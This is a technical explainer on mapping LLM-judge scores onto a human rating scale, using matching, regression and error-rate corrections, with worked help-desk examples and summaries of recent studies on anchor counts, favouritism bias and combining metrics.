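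All the maps in the table are increasing, so they keep single answers in the judge's order. The order of the chatbots' averages can still change if the map is not a straight line. Suppose one chatbot gets an 8 on all of 100 questions, and another gets eleven 9s, ten 7s and seventy-nine 8s. Before mapping, the second has the higher average, 8.01 against 8.00. After the averaged quantile map, its average is lower, 5.98 against 6.00, because dropping from 8 to 7 lowers the mapped score by 3 points, while rising from 8 to 9 raises it by only 2.5. The company should therefore map the scores of single answers first and average them afterwards.

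Mean and spread matching turns the three chatbots' scores of 8.4, 8.2 and 8.0 into 7.1, 6.5 and 5.9. The first chatbot's lead grows from 0.2 points to 0.6, but it is no more certain, because random errors and favouritism grow by the same factor. If the judge gives a chatbot from its own family an extra 0.35 points, as in the earlier example, mapping increases that bonus to about 1.1 points.

Fitting a separate map for each chatbot would remove the favouritism, but it would also remove every real difference between the chatbots. If the company matched each chatbot's scores to the same ten human ratings, all three would average 5.9, so it needs to use one map for all of them.

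The biggest weakness of matching is that it ignores which human score belongs to which answer. A judge that gave two 7s, six 8s and two 9s at random would get the same map as a good judge that gave the same mix of scores. Its mapped scores would have a plausible average and spread but would be useless for assessing any answer. The company should therefore check the judge's rank correlation with human scores before fitting a map.

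### Predicting the human score

Regression does use the pairs. It asks what people would give, on average, to answers that the judge scored 9. Linear regression finds the straight line with the smallest squared error, which is

$$g(j) = \bar h + r\,\frac{s_h}{s_j}\,(j - \bar j)$$

Regression uses the formula for mean and spread matching with one extra factor, the correlation r between the judge's scores and the human scores. The two methods give the same result when r is 1, and regression gives every answer the average human score when r is 0.

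Isotonic regression drops the straight line and requires only that a higher judge score never gets a lower prediction:

$$\text{choose a non-decreasing } g \text{ that minimises } \sum_i \big(h_i - g(j_i)\big)^2$$

Isotonic regression starts with the average human score for each judge score. If a higher judge score has a lower average than the one before it, the method merges the two groups and averages their human scores together. It repeats this until the averages never fall as the judge score rises.

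The table shows one way in which the ten anchors could be paired. The correlation is about 0.5.

| Judge score | Human scores for these answers | Mean and spread matching | Linear regression | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4, 5 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 2, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 9 | 7, 8 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 7.5 |

People gave the two answers that the judge scored 9 an average of 7.5, so 7.4 is a much better prediction of how people would score such an answer than 8.9. The judge's high scores are partly luck, so answers with a 9 are usually less outstanding than their score suggests. Regression corrects for this by pulling predictions towards the average.

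Isotonic regression can create new ties. Suppose people had instead given the judge's 7s a 6 and a 7, its 9s an 8 and a 9, and its 8s the remaining scores. The averages would be 6.5 for a 7, 4.8 for an 8 and 8.5 for a 9. Because the average for a 7 is higher than the average for an 8, the method merges them, and both a 7 and an 8 become 5.25.

Regression also reveals when a judge is useless, which matching can't do. If the judge gave its 9s to the two worst answers and its 7s to the two best, isotonic regression would predict 5.9 for every answer, and the line fitted by linear regression would slope downwards.

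*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to correct three LLM judges that were stricter than doctors. It fitted a separate map for each judge on each of four scores, such as clinical reasoning and patient safety, using 330 evaluations by an expert panel. The corrected scores had the same average as the panel's, and the judges agreed with one another much more closely, but the scores were also less spread out. The paper attributes the narrower spread to the five-point limit, since the maps raised all the scores and none could go above 5. Regression usually narrows the spread even without such a limit, because it pulls scores towards the average.

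The right amount of flexibility in the map depends partly on the number of anchors. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) recommends starting with a straight line and moving to a flexible map of the whole distribution only when there are plenty of anchors.

### When to match and when to predict

For the quality of a single answer, prediction is the better choice. The expected squared errors on the anchors are

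$$\text{matching: } 2s_h^2(1-r) \qquad \text{linear regression: } s_h^2(1-r^2)$$

where matching means mean and spread matching. Giving every answer the human average has an error of s_h², which is 3.7 in the example. Regression reduces this to 2.8. At a correlation of 0.5, matching has an error of 3.7 too, so it is no more accurate than ignoring the judge. Below 0.5 it is worse.

Many judges are in that range. In Züfle and colleagues' study, the highest rank correlation between a judge and the speakers' own ratings was 0.32, so the matched scores are poor guesses about any one conversation. But the study aimed to put different judges on a shared scale, and matching is the right method for that. Prediction would give each judge's scores a different spread, equal to the spread of the human ratings multiplied by the judge's correlation with them. A judge with a correlation of 0.8 would keep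 80% of the human spread and a judge with 0.4 only 40%, so an 8 would still be more unusual from the second judge than from the first.

Matching also better estimates how many answers are very good or very bad. People scored two of the ten anchors at 4 or lower. Mean and spread matching puts two answers at 2.9, while regression predicts nothing below 4.4, so the company might conclude that it had no bad answers. Subasic and colleagues warn that a method can have a low average error simply because it pushes every prediction towards the middle. But matching gets only the number of bad answers right. People gave the two answers it puts at 2.9 a 4 and a 5, and the judge gave an 8 to the answer that people scored 2.

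Predicting ratings from judge scores works well for estimating a chatbot's average rating if the new answers resemble the anchors. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses isotonic regression for this. The regression's predictions have the same average as the ratings it was fitted to. Individual predictions are pulled towards the middle, but this doesn't distort the average when the errors on single answers cancel out.

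The difficulty comes when a new chatbot is clearly better or worse than the ones that supplied the anchors. Suppose the judge's score is a straight-line function of the human score plus random noise. If people would rate the new chatbot D points higher than the anchors, its mapped average rises by only

$$\text{matching: } rD \qquad \text{linear regression: } r^2D$$

If the correlation is 0.5 and the true improvement is two points, matching gives an estimate of one point and regression gives half a point. Both methods shrink the improvement as if part of it were random error, but random error mostly averages out over hundreds of answers. A company using either method to check whether a new chatbot meets its launch standard could therefore wrongly reject it.

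Landesberg and Narayan therefore test the map on each new model. They take a small sample of its answers that have reference ratings and check whether the average difference between the rating and the prediction is zero:

$$\text{average of } \big(h - g(j)\big) = 0$$

One study tested whether a map fitted to one model's answers still holds for another's. If it doesn't, the researchers refit the map with ratings for the new model or make no claim about that model's absolute quality. They tried the test on answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, using GPT-5's ratings as the reference instead of people's. The map passed for three other set-ups, including a stronger model and one with a different prompt. It failed for a set-up designed to be unhelpful, overrating its answers by an average of 0.31, when the study treats differences of 0.02 as worth detecting.

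Landesberg and Narayan also offer a map that uses answer length as well as the judge's score. If the judge tends to overrate long answers, this map, unlike an increasing map of the score alone, can give different predictions for two answers that both scored 8 and can change the order of the answers.

### Percentile mapping to personality norms

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the block-averaging version of quantile matching to put behaviour and questionnaire answers on one scale. The benchmark tests whether language models act in line with the personality they describe in a questionnaire. A model makes a decision in a short scenario and explains it, and GPT-5.4 scores the response from 1 to 5 for a trait such as trust or anxiety. The mapping finds the score's percentile among the judge's scores for that trait, then replaces the score with the average of the human questionnaire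 scores in the same percentile range.

A mapped 4 therefore means that the behaviour ranks as high as a questionnaire score of 4 does among people, not that a person who behaved this way would typically score 4. How someone acts in one scenario is only a weak guide to how they fill in a questionnaire. When Yang and colleagues gave the same scenarios to people (47 or 94 per scenario), the rank correlation between participants' behaviour scores and their questionnaire scores ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. The judge was probably not the main cause of these low correlations, since it agreed closely with human raters on a sample of 200 responses.

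Regression would have given very different results. With a correlation of 0.21, it would predict a questionnaire score only about 0.4 standard deviations above average for someone whose behaviour was two standard deviations more trusting than average. The benchmark's main measure is the squared difference between a model's questionnaire scores and its mapped behaviour scores, so the choice of map affects how inconsistent the models appear.

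### A fitted model followed by matching

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combine regression with quantile matching. Their judge fills in a checklist, which produces a score for each trait, such as the quality of an essay's evidence or organisation. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples then combines these trait scores, the length of the text and the judge's confidence into a single number. Quantile matching maps that number to the human score at the same percentile and rounds the result. They freeze both steps before scoring new texts.

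The regression learns a weight for each signal, which can improve the ranking of the essays. Its predictions are too close together, and the matching step spreads them out again. On 7,421 student essays, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the matching step raised agreement with human scores from 0.657 to 0.708, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Most of the benefit depends on starting with good scores. When Hong and colleagues applied the same two steps to scores from a simple prompt that asked for one overall mark, agreement on the essays rose from 0.458 to 0.541, still far below 0.708. On a set of news and forum summaries, the correction raised another scoring method's agreement from a low 0.089 to 0.090.

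### A separate map for each user

People also differ in how they use a scale. A 4 out of 5 may be a complaint from someone who usually gives 5s but praise from a strict rater. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, a judge predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how satisfied a user will be with a chatbot's response. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore fit a separate map for each user.

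The simpler of their two maps shifts all the judge's scores for a user by the same amount:

$$g_u(j) = j + \text{user's past average} - \text{judge's average for this user}$$

If a user's past ratings average 3.5 and the judge's scores for that user average 4.2, the map subtracts 0.7 and rounds, which turns a 5 into a 4 and a 4 into a 3. The other map uses percentiles:

$$g_u(j) = F_u^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\text{rank}(j) + 0.5}{n}\right)$$

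The rank starts at 0 among the judge's n scores for this user, and the inverse of F_u gives the rating at the corresponding percentile of the user's past ratings. Those past ratings come from other kinds of task. For travel planning, for example, the map uses the user's ratings of help with recipes, gifts and learning new skills.

Neither map reverses the order of one user's responses, but both can change the order across users. In a test with 20 users and 1,594 responses, the judge's rank correlation with the users' actual ratings rose from 0.301 before mapping to 0.374 with the shift and 0.376 with percentiles. Some of the apparent ordering error came from differences in scale between users, which a separate map for each user could correct.

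To compare chatbots in their benchmark, Wang and colleagues adapt the percentile map by looking up each score's percentile in a fixed set of the judge's earlier scores for that user. A chatbot whose responses mostly score above the scores in that set keeps its advantage after mapping. Ranking each chatbot's responses only against one another would give every chatbot the user's usual mix of ratings, however good or bad its responses were.

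## How well the mapping works and how many human ratings it needs

Subasic and colleagues ran the widest test of these maps. They used five datasets in which people had rated texts from 1 to 5: one of news summaries, one of multi-turn conversations and three of answers to instructions. GPT-5, Kimi K3 (a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B judged the same texts, producing 62,621 scores. For each judge and each rated quality, the researchers held out 30% of the texts, fitted 17 kinds of map to the rest, and tested them on the held-out texts. They ran every set-up three times.

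The table shows the median results for some of these maps. The first row follows from the improvements that the paper reports.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mapping | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Quantile matching with the judge's probabilities | 0.53 | 0.24 | 55% |
| Average rating of the most similar anchors | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
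| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Neural ODE (a flexible curve) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 54% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Platt scaling (an S-shaped curve) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% |
| Median scaling (stretching around the median) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 45% |

Quantile matching reduced the median error by 31% and the distance to the human distribution by 28%. The mapped score still differed from the human rating for 45% of the texts, and the median rank correlation stayed at 0.494.

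Most of the methods reduced the error by similar amounts, but they differed more in how well they reproduced the human distribution. Linear regression left the distance from that distribution almost unchanged. Isotonic regression, Platt scaling and median scaling increased it, as did two methods not in the table. That fits regression's tendency to pull predictions towards the middle.

Quantile matching ranked first overall, but its lead is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. The conclusion puts it first in 11 of 15 combinations of dataset and measure, but the results table shows seven. The researchers fitted 12 of the methods step by step and charted each at its best point on the held-out texts. The other five methods had only one result each, and all ranked 12th or lower. Still, quantile matching had a lower error than isotonic regression even after both were fitted to all the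 data.

### Smaller judges

Mapping also brought most of the cheaper judges closer to the expensive ones in accuracy. Before mapping, GPT-OSS-20b's error was about 0.14 points higher than GPT-5's, and afterwards it was 0.02 higher, averaged over all the methods. Qwen3-30B's gap to GPT-5 shrank from about 0.24 to 0.07. Subasic and colleagues also added four smaller judges, and mapping closed about 35% to 45% of the gap to the large judges for three of them. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, fell further behind GPT-5, with its gap growing from 0.08 to 0.20. Up to 20% of its outputs were unusable, which may be part of the reason.

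This doesn't mean the smaller judges became equally good at telling answers apart, since even a useless judge can have a fairly low error after regression. Before the help-desk company replaces an expensive judge with a cheap one, it should compare their rank correlations with human ratings as well as their errors.

### Straight lines and curves

In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi compared a straight line with a curve for correcting judge scores, using two sizes of anchor set. The line comes from Bayesian linear regression, which also gives a range of uncertainty for each corrected score. The curve can take any smooth, increasing shape and comes from a neural ODE, in which a small neural network moves each judge score gradually to its corrected value.

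The data were 1,700 chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, whose scores served as the reference in place of human ratings. Morandi simulated the judge by calculating its scores from GPT-4's with a formula. The formula made the scores about 0.7 points too low on a five-point scale, narrowed their spread and sometimes favoured wordy answers. It also added a nonlinear distortion that no linear mapping can undo. The table shows the results on 200 held-out answers. KL divergence is another measure of how much two distributions differ, and 0 means they are identical.

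| Map | Anchors | Error in the average score | Mean absolute error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural ODE | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural ODE | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

With 100 anchors, both maps corrected most of the error in the average score. Adding another 1,400 improved the curve but not the line, which Morandi estimates stops improving after about 30 to 50. Morandi therefore recommends a line for 50 to 100 anchors and a curve for about 1,000 or more, with the switch somewhere in between.

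The evidence that a line stops improving early is good, because Morandi repeated that part of the experiment 50 times and the average error was 0.387 with 100 anchors and 0.384 with 1,500. The evidence on when to switch to a curve is weaker, because Morandi ran the curve only once. The line's advantage at 100 anchors is its lower KL divergence, 0.031 against 0.058, but the line averaged 0.060 over the 50 repetitions, so 0.031 may have been low by chance. The curve's advantage at 1,500 anchors depends on the bend that Morandi built into the judge. In Subasic and colleagues' test, which used real judges and human ratings, both methods had a median error of 0.55.

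Flexible maps need even more ratings when they combine several judges. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared simple ways of combining up to seven judges with a table that has a separate entry for every combination of their outputs. Many combinations are rare, so the table has few or no human labels for them. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 pairings of dataset and label budget, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table can be worth the extra labels when the right answer depends on how the judges' outputs combine. In simulated data with an interaction among six judges, its mean squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the labels covered the combinations.

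### Anchor sets of 8, 32 and 128

Züfle and colleagues tested how few anchors a simple map needs, using their recorded conversations between strangers. They fitted maps to 8, 32 or 128 conversations, either drawn at random or chosen by searching for a representative set. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the mapped and human scores on the remaining conversations.

| Method | 8 random | 32 random | 128 random | 32 chosen | 128 chosen |
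|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mapping | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Line with the smallest Wasserstein distance | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Mean and spread matching | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Multiplying by a constant | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Adding a constant | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Linear regression | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
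| Range matching | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Range matching was worse than no mapping at every size, presumably because it depends entirely on the most extreme anchors. Linear regression didn't help with random anchors, probably because the judges' scores correlated weakly with human ratings, which made the regression squeeze the scores into too narrow a range. Adding a constant doesn't change the spread of the scores, which may be why it did better with 32 or 128 random anchors.

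Züfle and colleagues recommend matching the mean and spread with 32 anchors, as a compromise between the noise of a small set and the cost of a large one. This method needs only a short formula and did best with eight anchors. With the chosen set of 32, however, it removed about 30% of the distance, while the line fitted to minimise Wasserstein distance removed about 41%. A team that can run a short optimisation has reason to prefer that line.

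Finding the chosen set also took far more than 32 human ratings, because Züfle and colleagues selected it from a large collection that people had already rated. A company with no ratings can't do this, so it has to draw its anchors at random. With random anchors, matching the mean and spread left a distance of 0.51 for 32 anchors and 0.45 for 128.

### Using a map on new material

Züfle and colleagues then applied their maps to a different kind of conversation. They collected 200 voice calls in which a person booked a flight for two people or changed one passenger's booking. The agent was either a human or one of four AI systems, and callers did each of 40 tasks with all five. For each task, an average of four raters compared the calls in pairs and decided which agent handled the task better and which sounded more human.

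The judges scored each call for overall success, humanness and task capability. Züfle and colleagues used the same map for all three, although they had fitted it only to the overall success of conversations between strangers. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between two judges' scores.

| Method | Task capability | Humanness | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mapping | 2.31 | 3.08 | 1.44 |
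| Mean and spread matching | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Line with the smallest Wasserstein distance | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The maps brought the judges' scales about 3 to 10 times closer together. This doesn't show that the judges agree better with people, because a map that gave every call the same score would reduce the distances between judges to zero. The human raters compared calls without scoring them, so there are no human scores to check whether the mapped scores are at the right level.

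The raters' choices show whether the judges could recognise the better call. A rule that always picked the shorter call agreed with the majority of raters 65.0% of the time on task capability and 60.4% on humanness. Human raters agreed with the majority of the other raters 84.2% and 86.7% of the time. Züfle and colleagues tested nine judge set-ups on both qualities, and only one of the 18 results beat the rule. That was Phi-4, which reached 67.2% on humanness when it listened to the audio. Qwen3-Omni did worse than guessing when it listened to the audio, at about 38% on both qualities. Mapping made the judges' scores comparable, but it can't improve these results, because an increasing map never changes which call scores higher.

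Length was also related to success differently in the new booking calls. Among the strangers' conversations, the longer one was more successful in 61.3% of ordinary pairs, while the shorter booking call was usually better. A judge that relied on length would have been somewhat useful for the strangers' conversations but misleading for the booking calls.

A map fitted on one kind of task can make scores on another kind less accurate than leaving them unadjusted. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had eight small judges estimate the probability that an answer was correct in eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and code. They fitted maps on one kind of task and applied them to another, in 448 combinations of judge and tasks. Platt scaling made the probabilities less accurate in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to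 make all the probabilities more or less extreme, did so in 13%. When they fitted temperature scaling to 16 labelled answers from the new task, the share of cases that got worse fell to 9%.

Four somewhat larger judges gave better probabilities before any mapping, and a Platt map fitted on other material made their probabilities worse in 55% of cases. The labels came from answer keys and automatic rules instead of people, so these percentages may not apply to helpfulness ratings. They suggest that a few ratings from the new material are more useful than a map fitted on other material.

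A map may also fail when the judge assesses its own answers. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o-mini judge its own code, and their map gave scores that were 0.065 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The company should therefore check the map separately on any chatbot related to its judge.

### How many ratings to collect

For single answers, extra ratings soon help very little. When Subasic and colleagues fitted maps to all the available ratings instead of the first 10%, the error fell by only 4.3%. Going by the size of their datasets, that 10% was roughly 60 to 170 ratings per map.

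They also tested when to stop collecting ratings. Stopping after 100 gave a median error about 9% higher than the best point in the same run, but only 2% higher than using all the data. Stopping after 200 gave an error 5% to 6% higher than the best point and about the same as using all the data. Five rules for automatically detecting when the map had stopped improving all did worse than these fixed limits. Quantile matching sometimes reached a good result much earlier, after about 1% of the ratings for the news summaries, but that is only about ten ratings, and a single good result so early could be luck.

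A chatbot's average needs more anchors than these results suggest. Most of the error on a single answer comes from the judge, which a better map can't correct. Over hundreds of answers, the judge's random errors largely cancel out, but an error in the map affects every answer. With linear regression, the 95% margin that this adds to a mapped average is roughly

$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\, s_h\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{n}}$$

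Here s_h is the standard deviation of the human ratings, r is the judge's correlation with them, and n is the number of anchors. The formula applies to chatbots that score close to the anchors' average, and the margin is wider for others. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 1.92 and the correlation about 0.5, which gives a margin of about 0.6 points with 30 anchors, 0.33 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. With 100 anchors, a mapped average of 5.9 could correspond to a human average from about 5.6 to 6.2, however many new answers the judge scores.

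When Landesberg and Narayan had 1,000 answers and reference ratings for 50 of them, uncertainty about the map accounted for around 90% of the total variance. The 95% confidence intervals that treated the map as exact contained the true average only 15% to 52% of the time. They raised this rate to between 93% and 99% by refitting the map to many random resamples of the rated answers and correcting each estimate for the map's average error on them.

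A small anchor set also can't reliably show whether a judge is worth mapping. If the judge's correlation with human ratings is 0.3 in a set of 32 anchors, the true value could be from about −0.05 to 0.59. With 200 anchors, the range is about 0.17 to 0.42. Mukherjee and colleagues rescaled the scores of a judge that agreed only weakly with people. With fewer than about 40 anchors, they couldn't rule out that the rescaled scores had no correlation with human ratings.

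*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition or measure, using a random sample of items separate from any data used to tune the judge. It also recommends correcting the judge's results however well the judge seems to agree with people. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 ratings for each new system, to check whether an existing mapping still holds.

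Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, bases the number of human ratings on the size of the difference a study needs to detect, and assigns more of them to the kinds of item for which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. The help desk might have people rate more complaints than questions about opening hours. It would then have to weight the ratings so that complaints count in proportion to their share of the traffic.

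The help-desk company could sensibly start with human ratings of about 200 randomly chosen answers, or about 67 for each of its three chatbots. That is enough for a basic check that one map suits all three. If a chatbot's mapped average falls close to the minimum score for launch, the company needs more ratings for that chatbot. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many ratings.

With 200 anchors, quantile matching can reproduce the human distribution, or a straight-line regression can predict single ratings. With only 30 or so, matching the mean and spread is the safer way to align the distributions because it requires estimating only two numbers. None of these studies gives a strong reason to collect 1,000 ratings just to fit a more flexible curve.

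### A separate map for each quality

The advice to fit a separate map for each quality rests largely on BiGGen Bench, one of five datasets Subasic and colleagues tested. They set the same target for all five, an error of no more than about 0.68 points. Most methods reached it on the other four, usually with less than a quarter of the ratings, but none reached it on BiGGen Bench. That dataset covers nine abilities and has separate written criteria for each item, but the researchers had combined everything into one overall quality.

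Using one map for several qualities can hide errors that separate maps would correct. Suppose the help desk's judge scores tone two points too low and completeness two points too high. The average error across both is zero, so a shared map would leave both errors in place, while a separate map for each quality would correct them.

This may not fully explain the BiGGen Bench results, because Subasic and colleagues also combined several skills into one quality in another dataset, FLASK, where most methods worked well. They didn't compare separate and shared maps on the same data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

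Separate maps need more ratings but not necessarily more answers, because people can rate the same 200 answers for both tone and completeness. If a quality has only a few ratings, Morandi's Bayesian method can link the maps, keeping the one with little data close to the average of the others. Morandi suggests that even five anchors could then be useful, but tested only one quality at a time. Linking the maps would also be risky in the example above, where the judge's errors on tone and completeness go in opposite directions.

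## Putting judge scores beside other metrics

The help-desk company may want one number that covers both helpfulness and accuracy. Suppose it also asks its three chatbots questions with known answers, such as the cost of express delivery. Chatbots A, B and C have judge scores of 8.4, 8.2 and 8.0, and they get 50%, 60% and 70% of the factual questions right. Which chatbot comes first depends on how the company rescales the two metrics before averaging them.

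The simplest way is to multiply the judge scores by 10. A then averages (84 + 50) / 2 = 67, B averages 71 and C averages 75, so C wins. The other common way is to standardise each metric by subtracting its mean across the chatbots and dividing by its standard deviation. The judge scores become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the accuracies become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so all three chatbots average 0.

They tie because standardising makes one standard deviation count the same on every metric. The standard deviation is 0.16 points for the judge scores and 8.2 percentage points for accuracy, so a 0.2-point gap in judge scores now counts as much as a ten-point gap in accuracy. On the 100-point scale, this is the same as weighting the judge 83% and accuracy 17%. A company that standardises to weight both metrics equally may not notice this.

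Now suppose C belongs to the judge's model family and gets an undeserved 0.2 points, which raises its judge score to 8.2.

| Chatbot | 100-point average | With the bonus | Standardised average | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 67 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 71 | 71 | 0 | −0.35 |
| C | 75 | 76 | 0 | 0.26 |

On the 100-point scale, the bonus adds one point to C and changes nothing else. Standardising preserves this favouritism and increases its effect, so the bonus turns a three-way tie into a win for C. The bonus also changes the mean and spread of the judge scores, which moves A up and B down even though their own results are the same.

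Mapping the judge scores to the human scale before combining them gives a result in between. Matching the mean and spread, as described earlier, turned 8.4, 8.2 and 8.0 into 7.1, 6.5 and 5.9. The combined averages are then 60.5, 62.5 and 64.5, so C still wins, but by 2 points instead of 4. The bonus grows from 0.2 to about 0.6 and adds 3 points to C's average instead of 1. The main advantage of the human scale is that the company can base the weights on how many accuracy points it would give up for one more point in customers' ratings, which is a business decision that can't be made statistically.

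### When a new model joins the comparison

Another drawback of standardising within the current set of models is that each new model changes the means and standard deviations, and so changes every model's score. The table shows how adding a fourth chatbot affects the original three-way tie, without the bonus.

| Fourth chatbot | A | B | C | Fourth chatbot's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
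| Judge score 6.0, accuracy 60% | −0.32 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.86 |
| Judge score 8.2, accuracy 20% | 0.71 | 0.27 | −0.17 | −0.80 |

Both newcomers come last, but adding the first puts C in the lead, while adding the second puts A there. A newcomer with a very low judge score increases the spread of the judge scores, so the normalised gaps between A, B and C on that metric shrink and accuracy decides their order. A newcomer with very low accuracy shrinks the accuracy gaps instead, so the judge scores decide the order.

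A fixed reference set avoids this. The company picks a group of models once, records their mean and standard deviation on each metric, and uses those figures for every later model. Adding a new model then doesn't change the other models' normalised scores. The reference models should vary in quality. If the company used only A, B and C, the new model with a judge score of 6.0 would be more than 13 standard deviations below the mean.

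The judge has to stay the same too. Kargi and Salinas point out in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) that Gemini 2.5's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, moving it from second place to eighth. Both published margins of error were about 2 points because they accounted only for the choice of questions.

In Kargi and Salinas's method, a judge compares a new model's answers with those of many models from a set of 55 that people have already rated on Chatbot Arena, and the results give the new model an Elo rating. They tried eight open models as judges. The judges' rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98, but the distances between models were wrong, with average errors of 28 to 63 Elo points. Every judge tended to rate strong models too high and weak ones too low. This stretched scale does little harm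 in a ranking based on the judge alone, but in a combined score it would give the judge more weight than the company intended.

They blame the usual practice of counting every win the same, whether the judge scored the answers 9 and 8 or 8 and 2. Their remedy turns the judge's score difference s into a probability of winning:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}$$

They fit β to the data. If β were 0.5, a lead of one point would count as 62% of a win and a lead of four points as 88%. With win probabilities computed this way, the average error over the 55 models, each held out in turn, was 17.9 Elo points. An error of that size would make an even contest look like 53 to 47.

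They also give each new rating an interval, based on how far the judge's ratings of other models were from the human ones. The interval should contain the human rating for 90% of new models, if they resemble the earlier ones. If the judge favours a new model much more than any in the reference set, that model's human rating could easily fall outside the interval.

Sood also prefers win rates to raw scores, because "A beats B on 63% of questions" keeps its meaning when the judge's scale shifts or its scores bunch together. In the GPT-4.1 nano data, when the judge scored one answer 0.1 higher than another on a scale from 0 to 1, there was about a 60% chance that GPT-5 also scored it higher. Across all pairs that the judge scored differently, it agreed with GPT-5 on the better answer 73.6% of the time, though the paired answers were to different questions. A win rate can be reported as a percentage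 beside accuracy, but it doesn't show how large the wins were.

### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

If the judge decides only whether each answer is acceptable, its score is already a percentage, but the judge's mistakes distort it, so it needs correcting before it is averaged with accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

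The correction needs two figures from a sample that people have labelled. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails. The pass rate that the judge reports is then

$$\text{observed} = \text{true}\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

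Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 62% of a chatbot's answers. The true pass rate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%.

The raw rate was only two points off because 60% is close to 67%, the true rate at which the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. With these error rates, the judge overrates chatbots below 67% and underrates those above it. A true difference of ten points between two chatbots shows up as only seven. Uncorrected pass rates are therefore too close together, and they have less influence than they should in a plain average with accuracy.

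Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies random error. If p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, and the company has n judged answers, m₁ labelled acceptable answers and m₀ labelled unacceptable ones, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0}+\dfrac{\theta^2\,\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

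With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. Without the judge, 200 random chatbot answers labelled by people would have given a margin of about 7 points.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable answers must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on human labels alone. At 90% accuracy, it helps when a chatbot's true rate of acceptable answers is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, where judging was easier, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

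With a tenth of the human votes in the Arena data as the labelled sample, the correction reduced the error in the win rates of all six models tested. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

### One correction for several models

A judge that isn't accurate enough to beat human labels on one chatbot could still save money if the company measured its error rates once and used them for every chatbot. That works only if the judge's error rates are the same on all of them. Suppose its specificity is 0.7 for a chatbot related to the judge, because it passes more of that chatbot's unacceptable answers. If the judge again passes 62%, the true rate is (0.62 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 53%. Using the specificity of 0.8 from unrelated chatbots would give 60%, which is seven points too high.

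Pooling the labels from all three chatbots still leaves an error in each one's corrected rate. With equal numbers of unacceptable answers from each, the pooled specificity is about 0.77. The correction then turns an observed rate of 62% into 58% for any chatbot, which is five points too high for the chatbot from the judge's family and two points too low for the others.

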